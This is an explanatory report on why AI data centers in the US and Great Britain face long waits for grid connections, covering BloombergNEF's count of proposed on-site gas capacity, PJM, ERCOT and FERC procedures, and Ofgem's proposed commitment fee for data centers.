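# Grid connection delays and on-site gas power at AI data centers in the US, UK and Europe

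## What BloombergNEF found, and how a data center gets its power

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that run day and night. Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid, the network of power plants, high-voltage lines and substations that also supplies homes and factories. Since the start of 2025, developers have announced many projects, most of them in the United States, that would instead generate electricity on site by burning natural gas.

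The energy research firm BloombergNEF published a widely reported count of these plans in *Powering the Data Center Boom* on 11 November 2026. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charitable organization of the company's founder, commissioned the report. BloombergNEF had tracked 181 GW of announced gas-fired capacity alongside data centers worldwide, including 165 GW in the US, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

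According to BloombergNEF, data center developers are turning to on-site power because grid constraints in the US and Europe are delaying new connections, and because a data center that starts early earns a great deal of money. Either reason alone would have little effect. A developer facing a wait of several years will build a power plant only if operating during those years is worth more than the plant costs.

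Estimates of how much revenue a data center gains by getting power sooner differ widely. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a power plant for 1 GW of computers at about $5 billion, and the revenue from running AI models for customers at as much as $100 billion a year. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* estimates that a data center earns at most $10–12 billion per GW. Both firms track these projects commercially, yet their revenue estimates differ by a factor of eight or more. Even on Cleanview's figure, if it is annual, the plant costs only about half a year's revenue. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF told MIT Technology Review that speed is the biggest motive for on-site power.

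The 181 GW figure covers data centers in general, including those unrelated to AI. It also combines proposals at very different stages, and BloombergNEF presents it as a sign of potential scale, not a forecast. The firm based an earlier count, of about 114 GW in March, on permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). A permit is much better evidence than an announcement that a power plant will be built.

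BloombergNEF also charts proposals outside the US and Europe, so the remaining 16 GW or so is not a European figure. Its executive summary opens with grid constraints in "the US and Europe" and does not single out the United Kingdom. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), a British commentator, notes in *Pipe dream* that the press release gives the US share but never names the UK. Figures for proposed on-site gas in Britain or Ireland will have to come from other sources.

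The report also recommends connecting data centers to the grid faster in developed markets. After reviewing 17 markets, BloombergNEF concludes that this is the more sustainable course, partly because it expects on-site gas to emit more than grid power. The recommendation doesn't make the count of announced gigawatts wrong, but it does make grid delay central to the report's account, and the count doesn't measure how much of the gas boom is due to grid delay.

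### Power and energy

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a site uses or makes electricity, while terawatt-hours measure energy, the total amount over time. By the rule of thumb in Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025), 1 GW (1,000 MW) is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, or enough for about 750,000 US homes. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. One that peaks at 1 GW but averages 80% of that uses about 7 TWh, but it still needs wires and power plants that can deliver the full 1 GW.

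BloombergNEF expects data centers worldwide to use 2,354 TWh a year by 2035, about 7% of all electricity. Dividing by 8.76 converts this to an average draw of about 269 GW. For comparison, Great Britain's peak demand in the winter of 2025–26 was 45 GW.

People also measure gas in terawatt-hours, so it is easy to confuse the energy in the gas with the electricity made from it. Anthony at GridteamAI assumes that the engines and turbines that fit on a data center site turn 40–50% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. At that efficiency, the 1,000 MW data center, running at full power for a year, would burn between 17.5 and 22 TWh of gas to get its 8.76 TWh of electricity.

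### Why a grid connection takes years

The developer first applies to the company that runs the network for a certain number of megawatts at a certain place. Planners then study whether the existing equipment can carry the extra load and, if it can't, what upgrades the network would need, such as a new transmission line or larger transformers, which raise and lower voltage. MIT Technology Review described this process as taking years, according to Newsroom America's summary. After the study, the parties still have to agree who pays, get permission for the route, order the equipment and build the upgrades.

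Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the request. A 1,000 MW data center needs as much power as 750,000 homes, all at a single point on the network. Planners also can't study it by itself, because if several other sites have asked for capacity on the same line, the upgrades it needs depend on which of them go ahead, and planners don't know which will.

Many of the projects requesting grid connections will not go ahead, because making a request has cost developers little. Holbrook and colleagues write that a developer could traditionally secure a credible site, even at gigawatt scale, for a few million dollars at most, and that this set off a frantic search for power in the US and elsewhere. Speculative requests take up places in the connection queue just as serious ones do.

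BloombergNEF therefore sorts the remedies into two groups. Some policies aim to keep weak applications out of the line, for example by requiring applicants to put down a deposit they could lose. Others aim to process mature applications faster. The evidence for financial commitments is that they shrink the line, and BloombergNEF finds it stronger than the evidence for requiring projects to be well advanced before they apply. Most of the policies are too new for anyone to know whether they shorten the wait.

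A region needs enough power plants, as well as wires, to serve its new customers. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that building new generation can easily take more than five years, and those plants must also apply for a grid connection. "The grid queue" in a headline may therefore mean either the list of customers waiting to connect or the list of power plants waiting to connect.

One is the list of customers who want to draw power. In Great Britain, the contracted demand on this list rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. About 73 GW of that came from some 315 data center projects, according to figures from the regulator Ofgem cited in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). Great Britain has about 2 GW of data centers connected today.

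The other is the list of proposed power plants that would feed electricity into the grid. PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers parts of 13 states from Illinois to Washington, D.C., accepted 715 such projects in August 2026. They total more than 200 GW, nearly half of it from gas plants, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Because the British figure counts demand and the PJM figure counts supply, comparing them would not show which grid is more congested.

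A developer who builds a gas plant for its own use can stay off both lists. In the US, such a plant can go ahead without approval from a utility or grid operator, according to Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap*, although it still needs permits. A developer who also wants to draw power from the grid or sell power to it has to deal with the grid operator.

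### Behind the meter: four ways to relate to the grid

The meter measures the electricity that passes between a site and the grid at the point where their wires join. Everything on the customer's side, including any generators and batteries, is behind the meter, and everything on the grid's side is in front of it. "Behind the meter" therefore describes where a power plant is, but not whether the site also has a grid connection. People in the industry use the phrase interchangeably with "off-grid", "islanded" and "microgrid", and Holbrook and colleagues complain that this leads to constant disagreement over definitions. They prefer to sort sites into four arrangements by connection.

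The table shows the four cases for the 1,000 MW data center. Figures for the three versions in which the grid and the plant are used together come from Holbrook and colleagues. The last two rows assume the same 1,200 MW plant for the other cases.

| Arrangement | On-site plant | Most the site may draw from the grid | Supply at full load | If the whole plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Backup only | 1,000 MW | Grid supplies everything | No effect |
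| Grid and plant together, grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 750 MW from the grid, 250 MW from the plant | Grid covers everything |
| Grid and plant together, plant-led, full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Plant can supply everything | Grid covers everything |
| Grid and plant together, plant-led, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | At least 750 MW from the plant | Site is 750 MW short |
| Export-only | 1,200 MW | Nothing | Plant supplies everything and can sell 200 MW | Site is 1,000 MW short |
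| Off-grid | 1,200 MW | Nothing | Plant supplies everything | Site is 1,000 MW short |

The third column matters most for the length of the wait. A site with 250 MW of its own generation and the right to draw 1,000 MW does little to ease the planners' job, because the network must still be able to deliver the full 1,000 MW if the generators break down. A site that accepts a limit of 250 MW needs a quarter as much capacity from the network, but it takes on a risk that the grid used to carry. If its own plant stops, it has to get 750 MW from batteries or backup generators, or switch off computers.

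The 1,200 MW plant is larger than the load so that some units can be out for repair while the rest power the site. A gigawatt of proposed gas capacity therefore usually serves somewhat less than a gigawatt of data center demand.

Export-only is the arrangement most easily mistaken for being off-grid. The data center has no right to draw power from the grid and may have no line of its own to it, but its circuits connect to a power plant that is on the grid. All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and when one fails, the momentum of the others reduces the disturbance. An export-only data center gets this stability through its plant, but it is also exposed to the grid's disturbances. Holbrook and colleagues note that whether the connection helps depends on how well the operator runs the grid.

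Some developers attach a data center to a large power plant and settle with the grid for the difference between the plant's output and the data center's use. Texas regulators approved such an arrangement in May 2026 for a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. If the plant previously supplied the public, the arrangement leaves less power for everyone else. According to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, both such arrangements approved by that month require the plant to return its full output to the grid, and the data center to cut its use or switch to backup, within 30 minutes of an instruction from ERCOT.

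An off-grid site avoids obligations like that one, but it also gets no help from the grid. Its own equipment has to match every change in the computers' demand and cover every breakdown. By July 2026, local opposition and concerns about reliability had begun to trouble the largest of these projects, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Engineers express reliability in "nines". Two nines means the power is on 99% of the time, which allows almost 88 hours of outage a year, and three nines, or 99.9%, allows just under nine hours. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for two or three nines while off-grid and expect to add another once they connect to the grid, which would cut the expected outage to a tenth.

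A site can also move from one arrangement to another. "Islanded" properly describes a site that has a grid connection but temporarily disconnects and runs on its own generators. With bridge power, the change is more lasting. The developer starts off-grid, or nearly so, and when the utility delivers the connection, the grid takes over the supply and the generators become the backup. Holbrook and colleagues call this the most popular approach, because a large shared network is usually cheaper and more reliable than a private one. They give the example of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

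## Getting a grid connection in the United States

A developer who wants 1,000 MW from the US grid applies to the utility that owns the local high-voltage lines. In much of the country, a regional grid operator must also find capacity for the new load, and the state and federal governments share responsibility for the rules. PJM is a useful example of a regional operator because its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, described PJM's procedure at length in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (June 2026).

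### From application to energization

The application gives the site, the megawatts needed and the schedule on which demand will grow. Each utility in PJM has its own procedure for handling applications, and some have a separate one for large customers. The threshold for "large" varies. FERC suggests 50 MW at a single site, Texas law uses 75 MW, and the US Department of Energy has proposed 20 MW.

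The utility then studies its own lines, and PJM checks the effect on the wider network. If the data center will buy its power through a utility that already has transmission service from PJM, that utility notifies PJM of the new load and does most of the planning itself. If someone requests new transmission service for the site, PJM may require a system impact study to determine whether the network has enough capacity, what the upgrades will cost and roughly when the site can connect. PJM's rules contain no study requirements written for large loads, but the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central US, has had such requirements since January 2026. SPP can ask for up to three extra studies, including a detailed simulation of how the site behaves in split-second disturbances.

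Applicants pay for these studies. According to FERC, SPP charges a non-refundable fee of $10,000 and a deposit of $100,000, plus $200,000 if the site needs the detailed simulation. The local utility can ask for another $25,000. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests, but the full $335,000 is small compared with the few million dollars a developer may spend securing a site, so the charges probably deter only the least serious applicants.

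Developers commit large sums when they sign a contract with the utility. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, report that utilities increasingly want security deposits, letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the developer doesn't) or take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for power whether or not it uses it. The data center company Switch arranged a letter-of-credit facility of several billion dollars in 2026 to back such obligations. The utility often commits to much less, and in many cases pays no penalty for delivering late. The article gives the example of a utility that promises 500 MW for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive sooner. This two-year delay shouldn't be read as an average, since it is an illustration published by SemiAnalysis, which sells data on on-site power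 and argues that on-site power is often the better choice.

Once the contract is signed, the utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades. Lead times for high-power transformers have reached as much as five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). Who pays depends on how the upgrade came about. In PJM, a customer that requests new transmission service pays the full cost of the upgrades its request requires. But when an upgrade comes from a utility's own local planning, PJM's rules spread the cost over all transmission customers in that utility's zone, and the cost of major regional lines can be spread more widely. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in the zone around northern Virginia, mostly from data centers, had led to some $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Households in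 other states can therefore bear some of the cost of these connections, and part of the current argument over the rules is about protecting them.

Energization, the last step, usually happens in stages as buildings open. SPP requires large sites to send it live data, let grid operators disconnect them remotely, and change their demand by no more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1,000 MW data center needs 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

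A site may also start on a flexible connection before the upgrades are finished. In June 2026 FERC approved an SPP service that supplies large loads whenever the network has spare capacity, for up to seven years, while the customer arranges firm supply. FERC has also ordered PJM to offer three services to data centers that share a connection with a power plant. One lasts until the upgrades are ready. The other two let the customer contract for a limited amount of grid power, on firm or non-firm terms.

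### Who decides what

Texas has its own column in the table below because its main grid lies entirely within the state, so FERC has little authority over it.

| Body | In the PJM region | In most of Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Takes the application, studies its own lines, signs the contract, builds the upgrades | Takes the application and passes it to ERCOT, builds the upgrades |
| Regional grid operator | PJM studies the wider network and checks that local upgrades do no harm elsewhere | ERCOT studies large requests together and sets how much each site may draw |
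| State | Approves the prices and terms on which utilities serve retail customers | The Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises ERCOT and approves its rules |
| FERC | Approves PJM's transmission charges and its rules for using the network | Almost no role |

A developer in PJM can have an agreement with the utility and still depend on decisions by PJM, the state commission and FERC, which are not parties to that agreement.

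### How long it takes

The best-known figure comes from Northern Virginia, where the main utility, Dominion Energy, said in 2024 that a new data center needing more than 100 MW could wait as long as seven years. That figure and "as long as a decade", which also appears in reports about grid delays, are worst cases rather than typical waits.

PJM as a whole has no comparable number, because applicants deal with individual utilities that follow different procedures. In November 2026, PJM asked FERC to let it study new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Construction would take additional time.

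In central Ohio, which lies within PJM, the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023 and did not resume until new rules took effect in mid-2025. A new data center could therefore wait more than two years before anyone began to build a line. Demand in the state is still rising fast. AES Ohio, a neighboring utility, told FERC that it expects 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

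Under the rules ERCOT first proposed for its current group study in Texas, developers had to submit full project details by 15 July 2026, and the study would allocate capacity for each year from 2028 to 2032, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*. A successful applicant would therefore get power roughly one and a half to six and a half years after the deadline. This estimate excludes the time a project had already spent in line, as well as projects that ERCOT puts off to a later study.

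National figures often cover a longer period than the wait for a grid connection. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts the time from the start of planning to the end of construction at 5.3 years for data centers belonging to the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon) and 8.4 years for all others. Planning takes 3 years for the cloud companies and 5.7 for the others, which leaves 2.3 and 2.7 years for construction, so nearly all of the difference comes from planning.

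BloombergNEF's totals include the wait for a grid connection but don't show it separately. Planning also includes finding land, getting permits and raising money, and a utility can build its upgrades while the developer builds the data center. Adding seven years for the grid to the 8.4 years of development would therefore count some of the time twice, and the 8.4 years aren't all spent waiting for the grid. Experience may explain much of the difference between the two groups. Latitude Media reports that first-time developers are behind most new projects, and that getting a project connected takes expertise in finance, land and power contracts that is hard to fake.

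### Ohio's large-load tariff

AEP Ohio, legally Ohio Power Company, had requests for more than 30 GW before it reopened to data centers. In July 2025 the state's utilities commission approved a tariff, a set of prices and terms, for new data centers above 25 MW. Each must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years. A developer who reserved 1,000 MW but needed only 400 MW would still pay for 850 MW.

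After that, the utility's pipeline fell to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF, which cites the case as its example of a financial commitment that works. The drop of more than half is strong evidence that much of the demand was not firm enough for anyone to pay for. It should also make planning easier for the applicants who stayed.

The figure is weaker evidence about waiting times, which it doesn't measure. The 13 GW still need lines, transformers and power plants. A withdrawn request doesn't always mean an abandoned data center, since the developer may have applied to another utility or decided to generate power on site. The rule also favors companies with good credit, which don't necessarily have the most advanced projects.

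### Batch Zero and the Texas pause

As of June 2026, Texas had requests to connect 438 GW of large loads, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). This total is more than twice the 194 GW that BloombergNEF expects all US data centers to reach by 2035.

ERCOT used to study such requests one at a time. Each new project changed the assumptions behind studies already under way, so ERCOT had to keep repeating them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*. Batch Zero, which Texas approved in June 2026, replaces this with a single study of many projects. ERCOT first checks how mature and committed each project is. It then divides the available capacity for each year among those that qualify, and lists the upgrades they need and the cost. Projects that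 don't qualify wait for a later batch. Developers submitted about 205 GW of projects for Batch Zero, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026), so this batch alone exceeds BloombergNEF's national forecast.

Every site in the study will get a withdrawal limit, the most it may draw from the grid regardless of how much it generates itself. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe two ways of starting up under a limit that is too low for the whole site. A data center with its own new generation might run 1,000 MW of computers while drawing no more than 100 MW from the grid. One without generation can connect at its full size if, until new lines remove the need, it lets ERCOT reduce its draw when lines are overloaded, for example from 150 MW to 100 MW. The first option lets a developer energize more of the site sooner within existing capacity, but ERCOT states explicitly that it is not a faster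 connection.

BloombergNEF found no evidence yet that ERCOT's Batch Zero study helps, but little evidence could exist before the study is finished. Results were originally due in January 2027 and are now due on 9 April 2027.

A second delay came from the governor. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott directed ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data center project in the queue before approving any new connection. ERCOT had planned to tell applicants that week how it had classified their projects, but it announced the same day, in *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), that it would not. The audit asks developers about water use, tax incentives, effects on the community and who owns the project, as well as electricity, and ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers, according to *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026).

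The pause soon became narrower than the governor's letter suggested. Later in August, the commission allowed ERCOT to keep processing projects during the audit, the law firm Pillsbury reports. But ERCOT said that no large data center would get final approval until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT aimed to complete the audit by December, Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

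BloombergNEF estimated in August that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). But Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* pointed out that the April date for the study's results had not moved. If ERCOT keeps to both dates, the projects in Batch Zero will lose little time. Projects outside it are worse off because nobody yet knows what process will follow.

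The audit adds to Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes as the foundation of the current oversight. The law requires customers with loads of 75 MW or more to disclose information about their projects and to cut their use of grid power in certain conditions.

### Bring your own generation

Ohio's tariff and Batch Zero mainly address the queue of customers waiting to connect, while rules on bringing your own generation respond to the shortage of power plants. PJM holds auctions to pay plant owners in advance for being available in a given year, and the auction for 2027–28 fell 6,623 MW short of its requirement, according to POWER Magazine. A data center that pays for new generation on the grid adds supply along with its demand, and in return the grid operator may let it connect sooner.

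Some grid operators have tried to speed up connections for large loads paired with new power plants. SPP runs a separate, quick study for a plant that will serve only a nearby large load, provided the two are no more than two substations apart. In Texas, a data center that brings new generation goes through three parallel reviews, which separately determine how much power it may draw, how much its plant may export, and which upgrades are needed. The Midcontinent grid operator, MISO, planned a fast track for plants that sit beside a large load and send no power to the wider network, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

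PJM wanted the power to cut supply to large loads that had no matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, saying that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision leaves open whether such rules are acceptable in principle, and other operators included similar ones in the proposals they sent to FERC the following month.

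BloombergNEF concludes that such rules can speed up access to the grid, and adds that in many US regions the new plant can burn gas because the rules don't require clean power. But the new plant still has to be built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that gas turbines and the transformers that connect them now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months in the past, and that a gas plant for the grid takes at least four years in all. Approved projects can also fail. In PJM, projects totaling about 24 GW have collapsed since 2020 after signing full connection agreements, largely because of problems with permits, supply chains and financing. A faster connection study saves a developer months, which matters most when it has already secured the turbines.

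### The federal rulemaking

In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to standardize how large loads connect to the interstate transmission network. According to White & Case, the proposal covered loads of 20 MW or more, and the department asserted that FERC has authority over such connections. The proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which FERC describes as a "pre-proposal" used to ask questions before the agency drafts a rule.

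On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the regional grid operators, telling each to justify its existing rules or propose better ones, instead of writing a single national rule. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that FERC chose this approach because it has worked well before and carries less risk of litigation than a national rule. The drawback for developers comparing sites is that procedures will continue to differ by region.

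The order requires PJM to explain or fix its lack of a standard application and study process for large loads, a contract that keeps upgrade costs from falling on other customers, a service for loads willing to limit their use when the grid is under stress, and clear terms for power plants that serve a large load nearby. FERC said it did not want to disrupt agreements already under negotiation, so a developer near the end of the process should see little change.

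PJM's deadline was in August, but FERC (2026) granted it another 90 days to consult its members. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators filed their reforms in mid-November. PJM's reforms included a one-year joint study of data centers and nearby power plants, because the two together may need fewer upgrades than either would alone, and planners who study them separately would miss the saving. The reforms are still proposals, and no data center has yet connected faster because of them.

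### How much the grid has connected in a year

These queues can be compared with the most new data center demand the US grid has ever connected in one year. BloombergNEF's article on its July 2026 forecast estimates that record at 10 GW, while Tom's Hardware, reporting on the same forecast, gives 7.1 GW.

Neither article defines its figure. BloombergNEF gives 10 GW of "demand" and Tom's Hardware gives 7.1 GW of "capacity", but those terms don't explain the gap, since a site's demand is normally no higher than its capacity. The 7.1 GW figure may count only the power that reaches the computers, while the 10 GW figure may also include cooling and other equipment. The ratio of 1.4 would be plausible for that, but neither article confirms it. The 10 GW figure is more credible because BloombergNEF, which made the estimate, published it, and 7 to 10 GW is a fair range for the uncertainty.

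The articles also report shortfalls alongside their records, but the shortfalls measure different things. Tom's Hardware reports that 19 GW of demand would still lack power in 2035 even with on-site gas. BloombergNEF's 48 GW is the amount of on-site gas its forecast requires if the grid never connects more than 10 GW a year.

Both records are small compared with the queues. Even after the tariff reduced AEP Ohio's queue, the remaining 13 GW is more than the whole country has connected in any year. Connecting the 205 GW in Batch Zero would take the entire US grid more than 20 years at 10 GW a year, and almost 29 at 7.1 GW. Many of those projects will never be built, and past records are not a physical limit. But exceeding them by much will require more power plants as well as faster paperwork. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US is adding barely 15 GW a year of capacity that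 grid operators can count on when supply is tightest, and data centers have to share that with every other new customer.

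## Getting a grid connection in Great Britain

The publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO) decides who may connect to the high-voltage network in England, Scotland and Wales, and in what order. Three transmission owners own the lines: National Grid in England and Wales, and two companies in Scotland. Local network companies run the lower-voltage wires, and the regulator Ofgem approves the rules for all of them. Northern Ireland has a separate system and shares an electricity market with the Republic of Ireland, so the British queue and its reforms don't apply there.

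### From application to energization

A very large data center applies to NESO for a connection to the transmission network. A smaller one can apply to its local network company, which must by law connect premises on request, with some exceptions, according to Bird & Bird's *Reflections on the U.K. government’s pledge to turbocharge the data centre industry*.

Applying to the local network company rarely avoids the national queue. If the site could affect the transmission network, the company has to involve NESO for a Transmission Entry Assessment. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a July consultation on data center connections, examined 14.1 GW of data center projects on local networks. Only five of the projects above 40 MW did not need the assessment.

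NESO then makes the project one of two offers. A Gate 2 offer gives it a confirmed place in the queue and a connection date, while a Gate 1 offer is only indicative. To get a Gate 2 offer, a data center must show that it is ready, for example by having rights to the land or making progress with planning permission. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) explains that power plants must also pass a test of national need, which caps each type of plant in each region. Data centers face no such cap, so NESO can make Gate 2 offers for far more demand than anyone expects to connect.

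The developer has three months to sign the offer. Transmission customers that draw power must then generally put up security for the full cost of their connection, which protects other bill-payers if the project is abandoned. While the network company builds the upgrades, the developer must meet milestones by set dates, including an agreed construction plan and a final commitment to the project. The connection is then energized.

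In 2026, NESO was not taking new applications for transmission connections while it rebuilt the queue. The government wanted its first reforms in place before NESO started taking applications again, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

### What is in the queue

Contracted demand reached 125 GW by June 2025. Nearly all of the growth was on the transmission network, where contracted demand rose from 17 GW to 97 GW in seven months.

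Ofgem found that developers holding at least 9 GW in the transmission queue switched their projects from batteries to data centers between May 2024 and August 2025. The law firm Foot Anstey explains in *How the Demand Connections’ reform will impact data centre development* that they switched because the queue had too many batteries and data centers looked like a better prospect.

Projects of 100 MW or more account for most of the 73 GW contracted by about 315 data center projects. Forty projects of 500 MW or more account for 31.4 GW, and another 166 between 100 and 500 MW account for 36.6 GW. The 58 projects below 50 MW account for only 2% of the total.

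The 73 GW is well above the country's 45 GW winter peak and more than 30 times the data center capacity connected today. Ofgem estimates that building all of it would cost £693 billion, about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. By comparison, the four largest US technology companies together planned to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. Even spread over many years, £693 billion is a lot for one country to attract, which is good evidence that much of the queue will never be built.

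Ofgem published a newer count on 7 December 2026, with 75.8 GW across 373 projects. Writing for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, Campbell (2026) reports the figures in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*. The 150% is based on a UK peak of 51.5 GW. It would be 168% using Ofgem's peak of 45 GW for Great Britain. If the newer count covers the same kinds of project as the earlier one, the queue has almost stopped growing in gigawatts, and the average project has shrunk from about 230 MW to about 200 MW.

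### How long the wait is

Nobody can predict a developer's wait from the size of the queue, because many projects ahead will drop out and the grid upgrades the developer needs depend on which substation it will use.

Campbell, citing Ofgem's new analysis, reports that 8.2 GW of the data center queue, or 11% of its capacity, has a connection date by 2030. The rest has a later date or none. Connecting all 8.2 GW on time would be hard, because it would mean connecting about 2 GW a year, as much as the country has connected in total so far.

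The trade body techUK says in *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* that the wait for a grid connection is "up to 8 years". This is close to the seven years that Dominion quoted for Northern Virginia. Both figures are worst cases, not averages.

The dates in signed offers can also change. NESO had promised to protect the connection dates of 340 projects, but 210 of them will have their date or connection point changed, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026), which cites Ofgem. These projects come from the whole connection queue, which includes power plants, and a new connection point doesn't always mean a later date. Still, a developer planning to run a gas plant only until it gets a grid connection should allow for delays.

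National figures are a poor guide to west London, where data centers have clustered. Data centers there have competed with new housing and other businesses for grid connections, according to the consultancy Akerlof (2025). The Greater London Authority reports that London as a whole has about 1 GW of data center capacity in operation, roughly half the national total, and that connection data suggest this could grow as much as tenfold by 2050.

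Planning permission doesn't guarantee a grid connection. In August 2026, after a data center near Heathrow won approval, Ofgem warned that new data center projects could delay investment in the grid (Koopman, 2026, *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*).

### The fee and evidence Ofgem proposes

Ofgem calls a project speculative if it has no credible end user, or if its developer doesn't seem willing and able to finish it. Such projects exist because land is worth much more once it has planning permission and a grid connection. A developer can hold several sites in the queue, sell one or two and still make a good return. Ofgem argues that holding a place in the queue costs these developers little but harms consumers, because network companies plan for demand that won't appear and real projects wait longer.

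Its main proposal is a commitment fee for data centers of 40 MW or more, which account for 99% of the capacity in the data center queue. The developer would provide the money, or a guarantee from a bank or a qualified company, when it accepts its connection offer. It would get the full amount back at energization, but lose it if it pulled out or broke the rules. A developer that reduced its request would lose the share of the fee for the megawatts it gave up. Forfeited money would help lower network charges for consumers.

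In Ofgem's earlier call for input, 63% of respondents supported a fee and 12% opposed it. But more backed a fee returned in stages, or one that rises over time, than the lump sum Ofgem chose. Ofgem scored the three designs out of five on each of four objectives, and the lump sum won with 16 points against 14 and 13. It led only because it was simpler to run. Each design scored a total of 11 on the other three objectives, which were deterring weak projects, encouraging failing ones to leave and keeping the rest moving.

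Ofgem acknowledges that a developer who has already put up the lump sum has less reason to leave the queue when its project begins to fail, because it would lose the fee by leaving and might still be able to sell the site if it stays.

The second part of the package should help with this, because it would remove projects that aren't making progress. Ofgem prefers to apply it to data centers of 10 MW or more. The developer would have to provide evidence at three stages:

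- Soon after accepting the offer, a non-binding agreement with a customer for the computing power, or evidence that the developer will run the site itself.
- Later, an order for equipment with long delivery times, such as transformers or switchgear.
- When it agrees the construction plan, an independent certificate for the design, and either an investment-grade credit rating or legally committed financial support. A developer who intends to lease or sell the site would also need a binding contract. Ofgem favors one covering at least 20% of the computing capacity for at least a year.

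A project that misses a deadline could lose its place in the queue. Ofgem has no target for how many gigawatts should leave the queue, but it expects the fee to fall mainly on firms that acquire land and a grid connection to sell them. These include independent landowners, specialist land developers and some energy companies. The large cloud companies should find the evidence easiest to provide, since they are often their own customers. A new company may struggle to provide it, because customers often want a connection date before they sign.

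The rules would apply to projects already in the queue; otherwise they would do little about the existing 73 GW. Developers who have signed would have three months after the fee takes effect to provide the security, and those due to connect within six months would be exempt. Anyone who left before the fee took effect would not have to pay it. If the reform works, many developers should therefore leave before Ofgem has collected anything.

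None of this was in force by late November 2026, when Anthony at GridteamAI still described the fee as a proposal. The consultation had closed on 16 September, and Ofgem intended to decide before the end of the year.

### What the fee would cost a 100 MW project

Ofgem estimates that data centers cost an average of £9.5 million per megawatt to build, and proposes a fee of 2.5% to 7.5% of that cost. A 100 MW project would cost about £950 million, so its developer would have to secure between £23.75 million and £71.25 million.

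A developer who completes the project gets this money back, so the cost is having it tied up. Ofgem modeled a 100 MW data center that pays the fee in cash at the end of 2026. The table shows the project's net present value (the value at the start of its future profits, after allowing for the cost of capital), with the annual rate of return in brackets.

| Connection year | No fee | £23.75 million fee | £71.25 million fee |
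|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | £210 million (14.7%) | £205 million (14.5%) | £192 million (14.2%) |
| 2032 | £163 million (14.7%) | £153 million (14.3%) | £131 million (13.6%) |
| 2035 | £127 million (14.7%) | £113 million (14.0%) | £84 million (13.0%) |

Ofgem concludes from these results that the fee would not materially affect viable projects. That seems right for a connection in 2029, but less so for one in 2035, when the higher fee removes a third of the project's value. At the 10.95% cost of capital in Ofgem's model, £71.25 million returned nine years later is worth about £28 million at the start. The fee costs most for developers with the longest waits, who can't control when the network company finishes its work. However, cash is the most expensive way to pay, and a developer with good credit could use a bank guarantee instead.

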